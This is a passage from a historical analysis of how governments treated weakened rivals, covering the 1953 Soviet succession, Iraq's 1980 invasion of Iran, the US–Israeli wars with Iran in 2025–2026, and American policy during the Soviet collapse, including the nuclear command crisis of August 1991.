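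The Korean armistice was the one large success of 1953, and advocates of pressure and of conciliation can both claim credit for it. Gleason's minutes (1953) of a National Security Council meeting on 31 March record that Eisenhower and Dulles wanted to break down the taboo on using atomic weapons. But the Soviet decision to end the war came twelve days before that meeting and four weeks before Eisenhower's April speech, so neither caused it. Earlier pressure may have helped, since CIA analysts thought that the Soviet leaders had noticed a stiffer American policy in Asia and feared that the war would spread to China. Stalin's death also mattered, because he had been content to let the war go on. In May, American hints of escalation may have hurried agreement on the final terms.

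### Whether the West missed an opening

Historians still disagree about whether Eisenhower's speech was a sincere offer or propaganda, as the History News Network's *A Chance for Peace 1953* (2011) notes. The documents suggest it was both, because different people in his government wanted the speech for different reasons. Whether the Soviet leaders would have accepted a better offer is a separate question.

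The best evidence that the West missed an opportunity is that Moscow made the first moves on several issues and the West never tested how much further it would go. NATO analysts (1953) wrote that a firmer judgement of Soviet intentions would have to wait for negotiations, yet the American government kept putting off a meeting of leaders. The Soviet Union later met both of the modest tests in Eisenhower's speech, on Austria and on prisoners, which suggests that they had some chance of being met in 1953. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because West Germany had joined NATO by the time the Austrian treaty was signed, and Moscow may have had new reasons to show the benefits of neutrality.

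The case against rests mainly on Germany. Documents from Soviet archives show that Stalin's successors knew East Germany was in trouble. On 2 June they ordered its leaders to stop forcing the pace of socialism, partly because so many people were fleeing to the West. But they were trying to save the East German state, and the documents contain no collective decision to give it up. That spring, Soviet diplomats drafted proposals for the two German states to form a provisional government first and hold elections later. The American position, according to a statement in German History in Documents and Images, was that free elections had to come first. Under the Soviet sequence, East Germany's communists would have helped to set the terms of the vote.

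Beria may have been willing to go further. His colleagues later said that he had argued for a united, neutral Germany, whether or not it was socialist. Most of this testimony comes from the men who overthrew him and needed charges against him, or from memoirs written decades later. Even if it is true, he lacked a majority, and the idea had little chance after the uprising and his arrest in June. The United States did not want a neutral Germany either. The West may well have lost time on Austria and smaller disputes, but a German settlement would have required both sides to abandon their main policy in Europe within about fifteen weeks.

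### Helping one faction without knowing which

American specialists considered whether an offer could strengthen the more accommodating Soviet leaders, but they could not agree on who those leaders were. The CIA's *Princeton Consultants' Discussion on 18 and 19 March 1953 of SE-39* (1953) records an argument between George Kennan, the former ambassador to Moscow, and Philip Mosely, another specialist on the Soviet Union. Kennan believed that the leadership was deeply divided and that a new Western proposal on Germany would split it apart. The historian William Langer asked whether a Western initiative would instead unite the leaders, as foreign threats had usually done. Kennan replied that the proposal should not involve a threat.

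Mosely thought there was little in the Soviet leadership to split. He believed Stalin had arranged the succession and Malenkov controlled the system through the party secretariat, which handled appointments. But Malenkov had given up his post as party secretary on 14 March, four days before the consultants met. Langer wondered whether Molotov had been among the cautious leaders and Malenkov and Beria among the aggressive ones. At Harvard, Louis Nemzer told The Harvard Crimson that Malenkov would be much harder to reach an understanding with.

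These guesses were mostly wrong. Malenkov became the leading public voice for easing tension, and Molotov was among the most rigid of the successors. Beria, whom the Psychological Strategy Board's planners considered the most ruthless policeman, pushed for some of the boldest changes. The planners named Malenkov, Beria, Molotov and Bulganin as the Kremlin rivals they hoped to divide, but left out Nikita Khrushchev, who defeated all four.

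Even with better intelligence about the Soviet leadership, an American offer could have backfired. If Washington had identified Beria in May as the man most open to a deal on Germany and made him an attractive offer, he might have used it to win over his colleagues. They might equally have used it as proof that he was serving the enemy, and they made a similar accusation after arresting him. In early 1955 Khrushchev accused Malenkov of having sided with Beria over Germany, and Malenkov resigned as premier that February. An outside offer can therefore ruin the leader it is meant to help, especially if his rivals can portray the deal as a betrayal.

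An outsider can lower this risk by making offers that any successor could accept without having to defend his loyalty. The Austrian treaty came closer to such an offer than a German settlement would have, because it required the Soviet Union to give up an occupation zone rather than an allied state. Molotov resisted concessions on Austria, but Khrushchev overruled him, and Molotov signed the treaty in Vienna three months after Malenkov's fall.

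## Iraq's invasion of revolutionary Iran in 1980

Iraq went further in 1980 than Western governments had in 1953, when they argued over how to exploit a rival's succession but did not attack. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, sent his army into Iran on 22 September, nineteen months after a revolution overthrew the Shah, Iran's monarch, and brought the cleric Ruhollah Khomeini to power. Saddam wanted a quick victory, but the war lasted almost eight years.

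### Why Iran looked both weak and dangerous

Iran's new rulers distrusted the army that the Shah had built. They executed or jailed many of its generals, and by a common estimate had removed about 12,000 members of the armed forces by the time Iraq attacked. In July 1980 the government uncovered a plot by serving and former officers to take over the Nojeh air base in western Iran, bomb Khomeini's house and seize power. The plotters worked with exiles around Shapour Bakhtiar, the Shah's last prime minister, who had Iraqi support. The government arrested hundreds of people and executed many of them, including pilots it would need when Iraq invaded two months later. Seen from Baghdad, the failed plot suggested that Iran's officers were disaffected but could not remove Khomeini by themselves.

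Iran had also lost its main arms supplier. After militants seized the American embassy in November 1979 and took its staff hostage, the United States stopped supplying the parts that kept Iran's American-built aircraft flying. Some writers have claimed that the United States then encouraged Iraq to invade, because a war would make Iran desperate for spare parts and readier to free the hostages. But Saddam expected the Americans to oppose him, and the historian Hal Brands concluded from American and Iraqi documents that the "green light" was more myth than reality, according to a review published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars.

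But Iran also threatened the Iraqi government. Iran's leaders called on Iraqis to overthrow Saddam. His Baath Party was secular and his inner circle was mostly Sunni, while most Iraqis, like most Iranians, were Shi'ites. In April 1980 a Shi'ite militant tried to kill Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam's closest colleagues. Saddam ordered the execution of Muhammad Baqir al-Sadr, the country's leading Shi'ite activist cleric, and expelled tens of thousands of people on the grounds that they were Iranian. Border clashes worsened over the summer, and Iraq dated the start of the war to 4 September, when Iran shelled Iraqi border towns.

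### Opportunity and fear in the Iraqi records

According to Nelson's *Revolution and War* (2018), scholars usually argue that Saddam invaded either because he saw a chance for gain or because he wanted to stop Iran from spreading revolution to Iraq. Historians can check both explanations against recordings of his meetings, which American forces captured after 2003. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Saddam Hussein and His Advisers Discussing Iraq's Decision to Go to War* (1980) is a translation of a recording from 16 September, six days before the invasion.

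By then, Iraqi troops had taken about 250 square kilometres of disputed borderland. Saddam now wanted control of the Shatt al-Arab, the waterway on the southern border. In 1975 he had agreed at Algiers to share it with Iran, which in return stopped helping Kurdish rebels in Iraq. He told the meeting that he had agreed to share it only because his army had almost run out of ammunition.

Much of what followed supports the view that Iraq was seizing an opportunity. Izzat al-Duri, Saddam's deputy, called the moment a historic chance and warned that the land would be harder to retake later, even if Iraq became more capable. Saddam said Iraq would take its land back whenever it could, even if Iran's new rulers had done nothing to provoke it. Another adviser, Shibli al-Aisamy, thought Iraq should tell the world it was acting for its rights and not because Iran's army was weak.

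The advisers expressed less fear. One of them, Ali Abu Hassan, recalled that Khomeini had promised to "liberate" Iraq, and Saddam complained that Iran was again sheltering Kurdish rebel leaders. But nobody in the recorded discussion argued that the Iraqi government would fall unless it attacked. This is weak evidence that they were unafraid. Amatzia Baram, speaking at the Washington Institute, a think tank, about the captured records, said that Saddam's advisers thought survival depended on never giving him bad news. They would therefore have had reason to avoid discussing a possible Shi'ite uprising in front of him.

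The political scientist Gregory Gause argues from the timing of the invasion that Iraq acted out of fear. In The Wilson Quarterly's *The Devil Made Him Do It*, he points out that Iraq supported the Shah during Iran's internal problems from 1977, and held back after the revolution had devastated Iran's officer corps. It invaded only after Iran had encouraged revolt in Iraq and Iraqi Shi'ites had shown serious discontent. Pipes disagrees in *demolishing 6 middle east myths*. He thinks Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 exposed an ambition to dominate the Gulf and made the 1980 attack look like a grab for oil and land. But a leader can attack one neighbour out of greed and another out of fear, so the invasion of Kuwait is poor evidence of why Iraq attacked Iran.

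Timing alone cannot establish whether Saddam attacked because he feared Iran or because it was weak, since Iran became more hostile and more isolated in the same months. Iraq's earlier behaviour is more helpful. In the early 1970s Iran was hostile but strong, and Iraq made concessions. For most of 1979 Iran was weak, but a fairly moderate prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, headed its government, and Iraq left it alone. Saddam attacked when Iran was both weak and hostile. Fear gave him a reason to want the Iranian government gone or humbled, and Iran's weakness persuaded him that he could manage it.

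### A demand that Iran could not meet

Saddam told his advisers that Iraq would take one piece of land at a time and announce each step to Tehran, so that the Iranians would understand how limited its aims were. If they still refused, he said, he would push their heads into the mud until they said yes. He thought his army could reach Iran's heartland if necessary.

An official at the meeting described delivering one of these announcements to Iran's chargé d'affaires in Baghdad. The chargé complained that Iraq had left his government no time to show good intentions, and the official laughed off the complaint. Yet Saddam said that nobody in Iran obeyed Khomeini, the president or parliament any more, and that Iran's factions were closer to agreeing on war than to uniting for peace. He was demanding a quick concession from a government he believed could not make one, which is the problem with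 compellence that Schelling described.

Saddam also saw the main danger in his plan, which was that it could unite Iran's quarrelling officials. He said Iraq should try hard not to give them a reason to unite. Al-Aisamy worried about a long war that would drain Iraq, and Abu Hassan predicted that Khomeini would sooner die than give up land to a country he had promised to liberate. Saddam agreed with both men but still went ahead with the invasion.

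The invasion was hasty. Gibson, in *Re-Writing History*, thinks that evidence that Saddam decided abruptly to invade changes the accepted account of how the war began. An Iran Times notice of a military history based on captured records mentions a "bizarre lack of planning" and says that Saddam had purged his own officer corps to keep it loyal. This purge hurt his army, though he was counting on the effects of a purge in Iran.

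### How the war changed Iran's government

On 22 September Iraqi aircraft bombed Iranian airfields but destroyed few planes, and Iran's air force launched a large counterattack the next day. Iraqi divisions crossed the border and took more than a month to capture the port of Khorramshahr. They besieged the neighbouring city of Abadan but never captured it. Saddam offered a ceasefire within a week of invading, but Iran refused to accept one while Iraqi troops were on its soil. Most of the Arabs in Khuzestan, the oil province the troops had entered, did not welcome them, though many Iraqis had expected them to.

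The Iranian government released pilots from prison to fly against Iraq. Volunteers joined the Revolutionary Guards, a militia loyal to the clerics, which grew into a second army. But the invasion did not reconcile Iran's factions. President Abolhassan Banisadr, who commanded the armed forces, favoured the regular army, while his clerical opponents favoured the Guards. Parliament removed him in June 1981, while Iraqi troops were still in Iran.

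The Mojahedin-e Khalq, an armed left-wing Islamist group that had sided with Banisadr, then rose against the government. Bombings that summer killed the head of the judiciary, a new president and his prime minister. The clerics responded by executing thousands of people, and they won. A foreign attack can therefore strengthen a regime without uniting the country behind it. The war gave the clerics more armed men and let them accuse their opponents of treason. The Mojahedin later made that accusation easier to believe by moving to Iraq and fighting on its side.

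Iran recaptured Khorramshahr in May 1982. In June Saddam offered a ceasefire and said he would withdraw from the Iranian land he still held. Iran demanded reparations and Saddam's removal, and in July it invaded Iraq. Historians still disagree about why, because they depend heavily on memoirs that Iranian leaders wrote after the war had gone badly. Some stress religious zeal and the Guards' ambitions, while others stress a fear that Saddam would rearm and attack again. That fear was reasonable, since he had renounced the 1975 agreement as soon as he had enough ammunition. The war lasted until August 1988. In 1990, Saddam needed a quiet border after invading Kuwait, so he accepted the 1975 terms again.

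Estimates of the dead differ by hundreds of thousands. In 1988 Iran's government said that about 123,000 of its fighters had died and another 61,000 were missing. A dataset by the political scientists Bethany Lacina and Nils Petter Gleditsch puts battle deaths at about 645,000 for both sides combined. The Correlates of War project, a standard source for statistical work on war, gives 750,000 for Iran and 500,000 for Iraq. Its figure for Iran is about four times the Iranian government's count of dead and missing, so the totals are only a rough guide to scale.

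### Walt's theory of revolution and war

The political scientist Stephen Walt argues in *Revolution and War* (2013, first published in 1996) that revolutions tend to produce this kind of war.

He argues that a revolution changes the balance of power between a state and its neighbours, makes the new balance hard to measure, and leads each side to exaggerate the other's hostility. Each side also exaggerates both its own vulnerability and its opponent's, so attacking looks both necessary and easy. The University of Chicago Magazine (1996) quotes him calling this a "bizarre combination of optimism and paranoia" and lists France in 1792, Russia in 1918, China in 1950 and Iran in 1980 as examples.

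Political scientists call such apparent ease of attack a window of opportunity. Iraq's leaders plainly thought they had one. Al-Duri said it would close, and Saddam expected conditions in Iran to change. Each government also overestimated how fragile the other was. Saddam expected Iran's divisions to prevent an effective defence, and Khomeini expected Iraq's Shi'ites to rise up. But most Iraqi Shi'ites stayed loyal enough to fill the ranks of Saddam's infantry for eight years.

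The "paranoia" is harder to confirm because Iranian leaders did encourage revolt in Iraq, and Iraq did help people who were trying to overthrow Khomeini. Each side may have exaggerated the threat, but the threat was real. To test Walt's claim fully, historians would need records of what Iran's leaders believed in 1980, and Gibson thinks Tehran is unlikely to release them soon.

In *Spirals of Suspicion*, Colburn criticises Walt for neglecting how international conditions make these fears more or less dangerous. Iran illustrates Colburn's point. The hostage crisis had cut the country off from its arms supplier and left it with few friends, and al-Duri cited favourable international conditions as a reason to act at once. The revolutions in Mexico and Turkey, which Walt also studied, did not lead to wars on this scale.

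Walt advises foreign governments neither to appease a revolutionary state nor to intervene against it, because revolutions are hard to export and hard to reverse. A neighbour that knew this would have less reason to act quickly. Under this advice, Iraq would have defended its border and policed its own militants while waiting to see what kind of government Iran ended up with.

The case against waiting is that Iran would have been aggressive even if Iraq had not invaded. Its leaders called for revolution abroad before the invasion and later backed armed groups in Lebanon and elsewhere. They also fought on for six years after Saddam offered to withdraw his troops. On this view, war was already coming, and Iraq chose to start it while Iran was weak.

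The calls for revolt are the strongest evidence for this argument, because the invasion did not cause them. But encouraging rebels is very different from invading a country, and Iran's army could hardly have invaded Iraq in 1980. When it did invade in 1982, it had been at war for two years and fought alongside a much larger force of Revolutionary Guards. Without Iraq's invasion, Iran would probably have remained a hostile neighbour that stirred up trouble in Iraq. It is much less likely that it would have fought for years to remove Saddam.

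### Outside pressure on Iran in 2025 and 2026

The government that came out of that war faced larger attacks in 2025 and 2026. Israel struck Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Both countries said they were preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon. Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu also told Fox News that Iran's government might fall as a result because it was so weak. The government survived, and a ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear programme, but Iran then kept international inspectors out of the bombed sites, so outsiders knew less about what remained.

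Any patriotic support the government gained did not last. The United Nations reimposed sanctions in September, the currency collapsed in December, and large protests followed. Security forces killed thousands of protesters. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump and Netanyahu called on Iranians to take over their government.

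Trump soon explicitly demanded unconditional surrender and the selection of an acceptable leader, and said America would then help rebuild the country, according to the Washington Examiner's *U.S. intelligence report suggests Iranian regime is not at risk* (2026). The offer was generous to a future government but gave the existing one little reason to comply, because it lacked the assurance that Schelling thought a threat needs.

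Iran's clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba as his successor. About two weeks into the war, American intelligence agencies judged that the leadership was not in danger of collapse and still controlled the public, according to the same article. Mojtaba rejected ceasefire proposals that two other countries had relayed, a senior Iranian official said in The Hans India's *Mojtaba rejects ceasefire push*.

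Pressure sometimes preceded concessions. Hindustan Times' *Mojtaba Khamenei signals new Strait of Hormuz phase amid shaky ceasefire* reports that Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire in April after Trump threatened it with annihilation. Talks then failed, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. In June the United States and the Iranian leadership it had tried to replace signed a memorandum to end the war. HotNews.ro's *Iranul anunță că „dușmanul răuvoitor” a fost învins printr-o „lovitură decisivă* reports that Trump, who had called Mojtaba Khamenei unacceptable, was by then saying that they got along quite well.

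The memorandum did not last, and the ceasefire broke down on 8 July after Iranian attacks on merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil. Later that month American analysts concluded that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). By September they thought that Tehran better understood its own strength and the limits of American pressure, ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) reported. If they were right, Iran's leaders had learned from months of attacks how much they could withstand.

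| | Iraq, 1980 | Israel and the United States, June 2025 | The United States and Israel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Recover border land and the Shatt al-Arab | Prevent an Iranian nuclear weapon | Prevent a nuclear weapon and, at first, replace the government; later, reopen the Strait of Hormuz |
| Expectation | A divided Iran would soon give way | Strikes would cripple the nuclear programme and might bring down the government | Iranians would take power once strikes had weakened the government |
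| Result | Eight years of war, stronger clerical rule and a return to the 1975 terms | Damaged sites, less inspection and large protests six months later | Khamenei's son in power, and no settlement by early December 2026 |

The evidence on cohesion is mixed. The Jerusalem Post's *Mojtaba Khamenei* reported him saying that he had approved the June memorandum only because of promises from the president and the negotiators. That left him free to blame them if it failed. He had not appeared in public by June, so outsiders could not easily tell how much he was deciding. In November Trump encouraged Iranians who had begun to protest again, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump inclined to resume Iran strikes after New Year if no deal*. The protests make it hard to credit the government's survival to a surge of patriotism. It may matter more that its security forces had kept obeying orders.

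It is too early to say whether the blockade will work. American commanders said in November that it had stopped Iran from exporting more than $30 billion of oil, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. On 4 December Iran's top security official said that the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions in full, and attacks on ships in November were the highest since May. Neither figure is strong evidence of whether Iran will give way, because a government can hold out for a long time and then give way suddenly. Outsiders also cannot yet tell whether the war has delayed an Iranian bomb or made Iran's leaders more determined to build one.

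American assurances have also been hard to rely on. In early November, Trump told CNN that new attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in talks (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026). The US had made no such conditional promise in March. But later in November, Trump said he would still go to war if given the choice again (JNS, *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’*, 2026), and on 4 December he said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

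Israel's politics added to the uncertainty. Netanyahu, by then a caretaker prime minister, was openly arguing for a return to war. CBS News reported that his opponents thought major fighting could let him form an emergency government and delay his removal from office.

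## The American response to the Soviet collapse, 1989 to 1991

From 1989 the United States, like Saddam Hussein in 1980, had to decide how to respond to a weakened rival. The Soviet Union was losing first its allies and then control of its own republics, but unlike Iran it had roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads. President George H. W. Bush could help the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, reform the country and hold it together, support the republics that wanted independence, or use Soviet weakness to win concessions that a stronger government would have refused.

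These aims conflicted. When Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, Gorbachev cut off most of its oil and gas. The United States had never recognised the Soviet annexation of Lithuania, but Bush neither recognised the new government nor punished Moscow, partly because he needed Gorbachev's agreement on Germany. His officials also disagreed about whether Gorbachev would last. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, predicted on television in 1989 that Gorbachev would fail, and the White House distanced itself from the remark. Philip Zelikow and Condoleezza Rice, who worked on Bush's National Security Council staff, later wrote a history of these years. According to Larson, in *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, they recall that Bush and James Baker, the secretary of state, decided to help Gorbachev succeed while securing arms agreements before he could fall.

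### German reunification

Bush avoided celebrating when the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989. At Malta the next month he told Gorbachev that he had not "jumped up and down on the Berlin Wall" because he did not want to make Gorbachev's life harder. But by early 1990 he was pursuing a united Germany inside NATO, which the Soviet government strongly opposed.

In February 1990 Baker suggested to Gorbachev that NATO's jurisdiction would not move east if a united Germany stayed in the alliance. The administration soon dropped this wording, and Russian and Western officials have argued ever since about whether Baker had made a promise. Later that month Bush responded to Soviet objections to German membership by saying "To hell with that. We prevailed and they didn't" in a discussion with the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl.

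Between May and July 1990, Gorbachev accepted that a united Germany could belong to NATO, and in September the two German states and the four occupying powers signed a treaty. It limited the united Germany's forces to 370,000 and kept foreign troops and nuclear weapons out of the former East Germany. Kohl's government agreed to provide about 15 billion marks in grants and credit to help bring Soviet troops home and house them. NATO also invited the Soviet Union and its former allies to send liaison missions. These assurances and the money, most of it German, made it easier for Gorbachev to accept the outcome the United States most wanted.

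The settlement was an American success, but it weakened Gorbachev at home when Bush was trying to keep him in power. Many Soviet officers thought Gorbachev had given away what the country had won in 1945.

### The Kyiv speech

In Moscow on 31 July 1991, Bush and Gorbachev signed START, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. Bush flew to Kyiv the next day and told Ukraine's parliament that "freedom is not the same as independence". He said Americans would not help people who replaced a distant tyranny with a local one, and warned against a "suicidal nationalism" based on ethnic hatred, five weeks after fighting had broken out in Yugoslavia. The columnist William Safire named the address the "Chicken Kiev" speech.

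The case for Bush's speech was that encouraging Ukraine to leave the Soviet Union might have wrecked a new treaty that Gorbachev had negotiated with several republics. The treaty, due for signature on 20 August, would have given them much more power but kept one army and one nuclear command. The case against the speech was that the United States had little influence on whether Ukraine would leave, and risked offending a future state with strategic missiles on its soil. Ukraine's parliament declared independence on 24 August, and more than 90% of voters approved it in December. The coup in Moscow did far more to bring this about than anything Bush said.

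Bush also helped Gorbachev more directly. In June the mayor of Moscow warned the American ambassador that senior officials were planning to remove Gorbachev, and Bush had the ambassador pass on the warning. Gorbachev did not take it seriously.

### Nuclear command during the August coup

The plotters of the August 1991 coup against Gorbachev included his vice-president, his prime minister, defence minister Dmitri Yazov and KGB head Vladimir Kryuchkov. They wanted to stop the new union treaty. On 18 August they isolated Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea, and the next morning they announced that an emergency committee had taken power. The coup collapsed on 21 August, after Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, led resistance in Moscow and troops in the city would not attack.

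In *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, edited by Sokolski and Tertrais (2013), Nikolai Sokov reconstructs what happened to the Soviet nuclear forces. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each had a portable console, called a Cheget, that connected them to the nuclear command system. On Sokov's account, the president could use his console to raise the alert level and, once the early-warning system had detected an American attack, to authorise a launch. The other two could normally use theirs only to confer with him, but they could authorise a launch if the forces were already on alert and the president's console had been out of contact for some time.

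This arrangement was meant to let the Soviet Union retaliate if an attack killed its president, but it also helped anyone who could lock him up. The KGB cut Gorbachev's communications at 4:32 p.m. on 18 August. The command system could not distinguish a dead president from an imprisoned one, so the two military consoles took over. The next day Yazov had Gorbachev's console flown to Moscow, where technicians reportedly erased it. Gorbachev was without it for about 73 hours.

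The plotters then raised the alert level. A submarine commander later said that the Northern Fleet's missile submarines had prepared to fire, even those tied up at the pier. At an air base near Khabarovsk, in the Soviet far east, the defence ministry's nuclear custodians loaded weapons onto strike aircraft, and the crews received envelopes with arming codes and target information. After an hour their commanders relaxed the order, giving the crews four hours' notice for take-off instead of one. Sokov thinks the plotters wanted to warn NATO not to interfere.

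Experts disagree about whether the plotters could have launched nuclear weapons. Sokov believes they could have ordered retaliation if the warning system had reported an attack, but he does not know whether they could have launched without such a report. Pauly and Sagan, in the same volume, think it plausible that they could. Tertrais, however, cites evidence that the heads of the three services with strategic weapons agreed to cut the plotters off from nuclear command. The Khabarovsk story suggests this protection was incomplete, because the air force's commander openly opposed the coup and his aircraft went on alert anyway. But the story comes from one unnamed navigator, and crews who obeyed an order to prepare for take-off might have refused an order to use the weapons.

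Washington could see only part of this. Tertrais reports that the commander of the Soviet rocket forces visibly lowered the readiness of his mobile missiles, allegedly to reassure the Americans. Another analyst thinks he recalled the missiles to base so their crews could be watched more closely. Satellites could probably spot missiles returning to base, but were much less likely to detect bombs being loaded for an hour at one airfield.

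In his first public statement on 19 August, Bush cautiously called the coup "extra-constitutional", a word his advisers chose because they might have to deal with the plotters. He condemned the coup more firmly later that day, and on 20 August he telephoned Yeltsin to offer support. He did not put American nuclear forces on higher alert. This mattered because the plotters already feared foreign interference and, according to Sokov, only a report of an American attack would clearly have let them authorise a launch.

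### Cheney's case for hastening the break-up

After the coup, Bush's advisers argued about whether to help the Soviet Union fall apart. At a National Security Council meeting on 5 September, Cheney wanted the United States to shape events instead of waiting for them. He proposed dealing directly with the republics and opening consulates in them. If democracy failed, he argued, the United States would be safer facing several small states than one large one. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, thought this was a barely disguised plan to break up the Soviet Union.

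Baker also expected the union to weaken, but he cared more that the republics separate peacefully, keep their existing borders, and honour Soviet treaties. He feared a violent breakup like Yugoslavia's and wanted one authority to control the nuclear weapons. Scowcroft was less worried about central control of the weapons. He later wrote that dividing the strategic arsenal among several republics would have been worth the loss of unified control, because it would have reduced the size of any attack on the United States.

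Cheney worried about a future hostile government in Moscow, which would have a smaller army if it ruled a smaller country, while Baker worried that a rushed break-up in the next few months could leave several governments competing for the same warheads. Cheney's policy might have reduced the long-term danger but made the immediate one worse.

Bush did not adopt Cheney's plan, but he stopped supporting the union before it ended. He recognised the three Baltic states in early September, a few days before the meeting. In late November he told Ukrainian-American leaders that he would recognise Ukraine if it voted to leave. The news reached the press before the vote, which angered Gorbachev. On 8 December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the Soviet Union. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December and handed nuclear command to Yeltsin.

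### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

Soviet commanders had reason to fear losing nuclear weapons even before the coup. In January 1990, during violence in Azerbaijan, a crowd blocked a runway near Baku as bombers prepared to fly nuclear weapons out. According to an anonymous participant quoted by Sokov, the crew fired an aircraft cannon into the concrete and moved the fire towards the crowd until people scattered. The Soviet military then began to remove tactical nuclear weapons, built for use on or near a battlefield, from most of the smaller republics. Sokov believes that by the spring of 1991 they remained only in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

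Tactical nuclear weapons worried American officials most, because there were thousands of them and many were small enough to move by truck. Bush asked for proposals in early September, and the Pentagon had a package ready in about three weeks. On 27 September, shortly before announcing it on television, he telephoned Gorbachev, Yeltsin and the British, French and German leaders. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) reports that Gorbachev was positive but cautious, while Yeltsin welcomed the plan without reservation. By calling both men, Bush avoided guessing which of them would be in charge when the promises had to be carried out.

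Gorbachev replied on 5 October, and Yeltsin repeated and extended Gorbachev's pledges on 29 January 1992. Moscow published no figures for the Soviet stockpile, so the last column of the table gives estimates for 1991 by the Russian analyst Alexei Arbatov.

| Tactical weapons | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 | Yeltsin, 29 January 1992 | Soviet stock, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
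| Artillery shells | Destroy all, about 1,300 | Destroy all | Production stopped | 2,000 |
| Warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles | Destroy all, about 850 | Destroy all | Production stopped | 4,000 |
| Nuclear mines | None left to cut | Destroy all | Production stopped | 700 |
| Air-defence warheads | None left to cut | Store centrally, destroy some | Destroy half | 3,000 |
| Naval weapons | Take off ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy many, store the rest | Same, and destroy some | Destroy a third | 5,000 |
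| Bombs and missiles for other aircraft | Keep | Offer to store centrally if the United States did too | Destroy half | 7,000 |

Bush also took all strategic bombers off alert, along with 450 missiles that START would have retired anyway, and cancelled several new missile programmes. Gorbachev took his bombers and 503 land-based missiles off alert, promised to cut to 5,000 strategic warheads instead of START's 6,000, and stopped nuclear tests for a year. In January 1992 Bush cancelled more weapons, and Yeltsin proposed reducing each side to between 2,000 and 2,500 strategic warheads.

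The United States acted without a treaty mainly because it wanted to move quickly. START had taken nine years to negotiate, and the Soviet government might not have lasted long enough to sign another treaty. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, describe parallel unilateral steps as a way to avoid long negotiations when the United States was especially anxious to act quickly. They add that Bush wanted to save money and that some allies no longer wanted American nuclear weapons on their territory.

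The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* reported that, just after the coup, Bush and Scowcroft also discussed how the United States could capitalise on Soviet weakness. Gorbachev had proposed some of the ideas Bush adopted years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016). By the time Bush adopted them, leaving Soviet tactical weapons in place looked more dangerous to Washington than giving up its own.

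The American cuts were weak evidence of good intentions, because most of the weapons had lost their purpose. With Germany united and the Warsaw Pact dissolved, American nuclear artillery in Germany could only have hit Germans or their newly democratic neighbours. A hostile American government might have scrapped it too. Taking the bombers off alert was more reassuring, since it made a surprise attack slower to prepare. But Bush's offer was useful even to a Soviet leader who distrusted him. Gorbachev's real reason for withdrawing weapons was that he might lose control of them, and the offer let him present the withdrawal at home as an equal exchange between superpowers.

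This did not work for the larger missiles. Bush had proposed eliminating all land-based missiles with more than one warhead, which would have removed every strategic missile from Kazakhstan and many from Ukraine. Moscow first objected that such missiles made up most of its strategic force and would be very expensive to replace. Sokov writes that two leading Soviet scientists urged Gorbachev to reconsider while he still could. But Moscow was also too weak to accept an offer designed to help it. Foreign Ministry experts later pointed out that Kazakhstan wanted Russia to cut its forces in proportion, and that Ukraine would not accept decisions about weapons on its territory without its consent.

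### What nobody could check afterwards

Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* notes that the promises were politically but not legally binding, and that neither side could verify them. They did not provide for inspections, and the two governments had not exchanged lists of the warheads they started with. A satellite photograph could show an empty storage site, but not whether the warheads had gone to a dismantling plant or another bunker. Moving a naval weapon ashore was also easy to reverse.

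Moscow could not be sure that its own warhead records were accurate. Sokov found that the hurried withdrawals from the republics had left poor records, and that officials had sent warheads to whichever depots were near or had room, sometimes exceeding safety limits. Russia apparently did not check its records against its actual weapons until a commission started work in 1996. Inspectors in 1992 would therefore have been checking a declaration that the Russian government could not have fully substantiated.

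The limited evidence suggests that both sides made very large cuts. The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to Koch, and a Russian defence ministry department later said that the country's tactical arsenal had shrunk by three-quarters. Some of these weapons were ageing and would have been retired anyway. In 2004 an American official said that Russia had not entirely kept its promises, and the Russian foreign ministry replied that the promises had been goodwill gestures, not obligations. Outsiders could not settle the dispute because there were no inspections and no agreed starting figure.

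### Predation theory

The political scientist Joshua Shifrinson thinks that Bush's reputation for restraint is largely undeserved. *Partnership or Predation* (Shifrinson 2020) tests his predation theory on the declines of Britain and the Soviet Union. According to the theory, a rising state supports a declining state that could help it against other threats and exploits one that could not. The declining state's military strength determines how assertively the rising state acts.

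| | Declining state has strong forces | Declining state has weak forces |
|---|---|---|
| Useful against other threats | Bolstering: limited help, since it can largely defend itself | Strengthening: intensive help, to stop it from collapsing |
| Not useful | Weakening: slow and careful, since it could fight back | Relegation: a quick effort to end its status as a great power |

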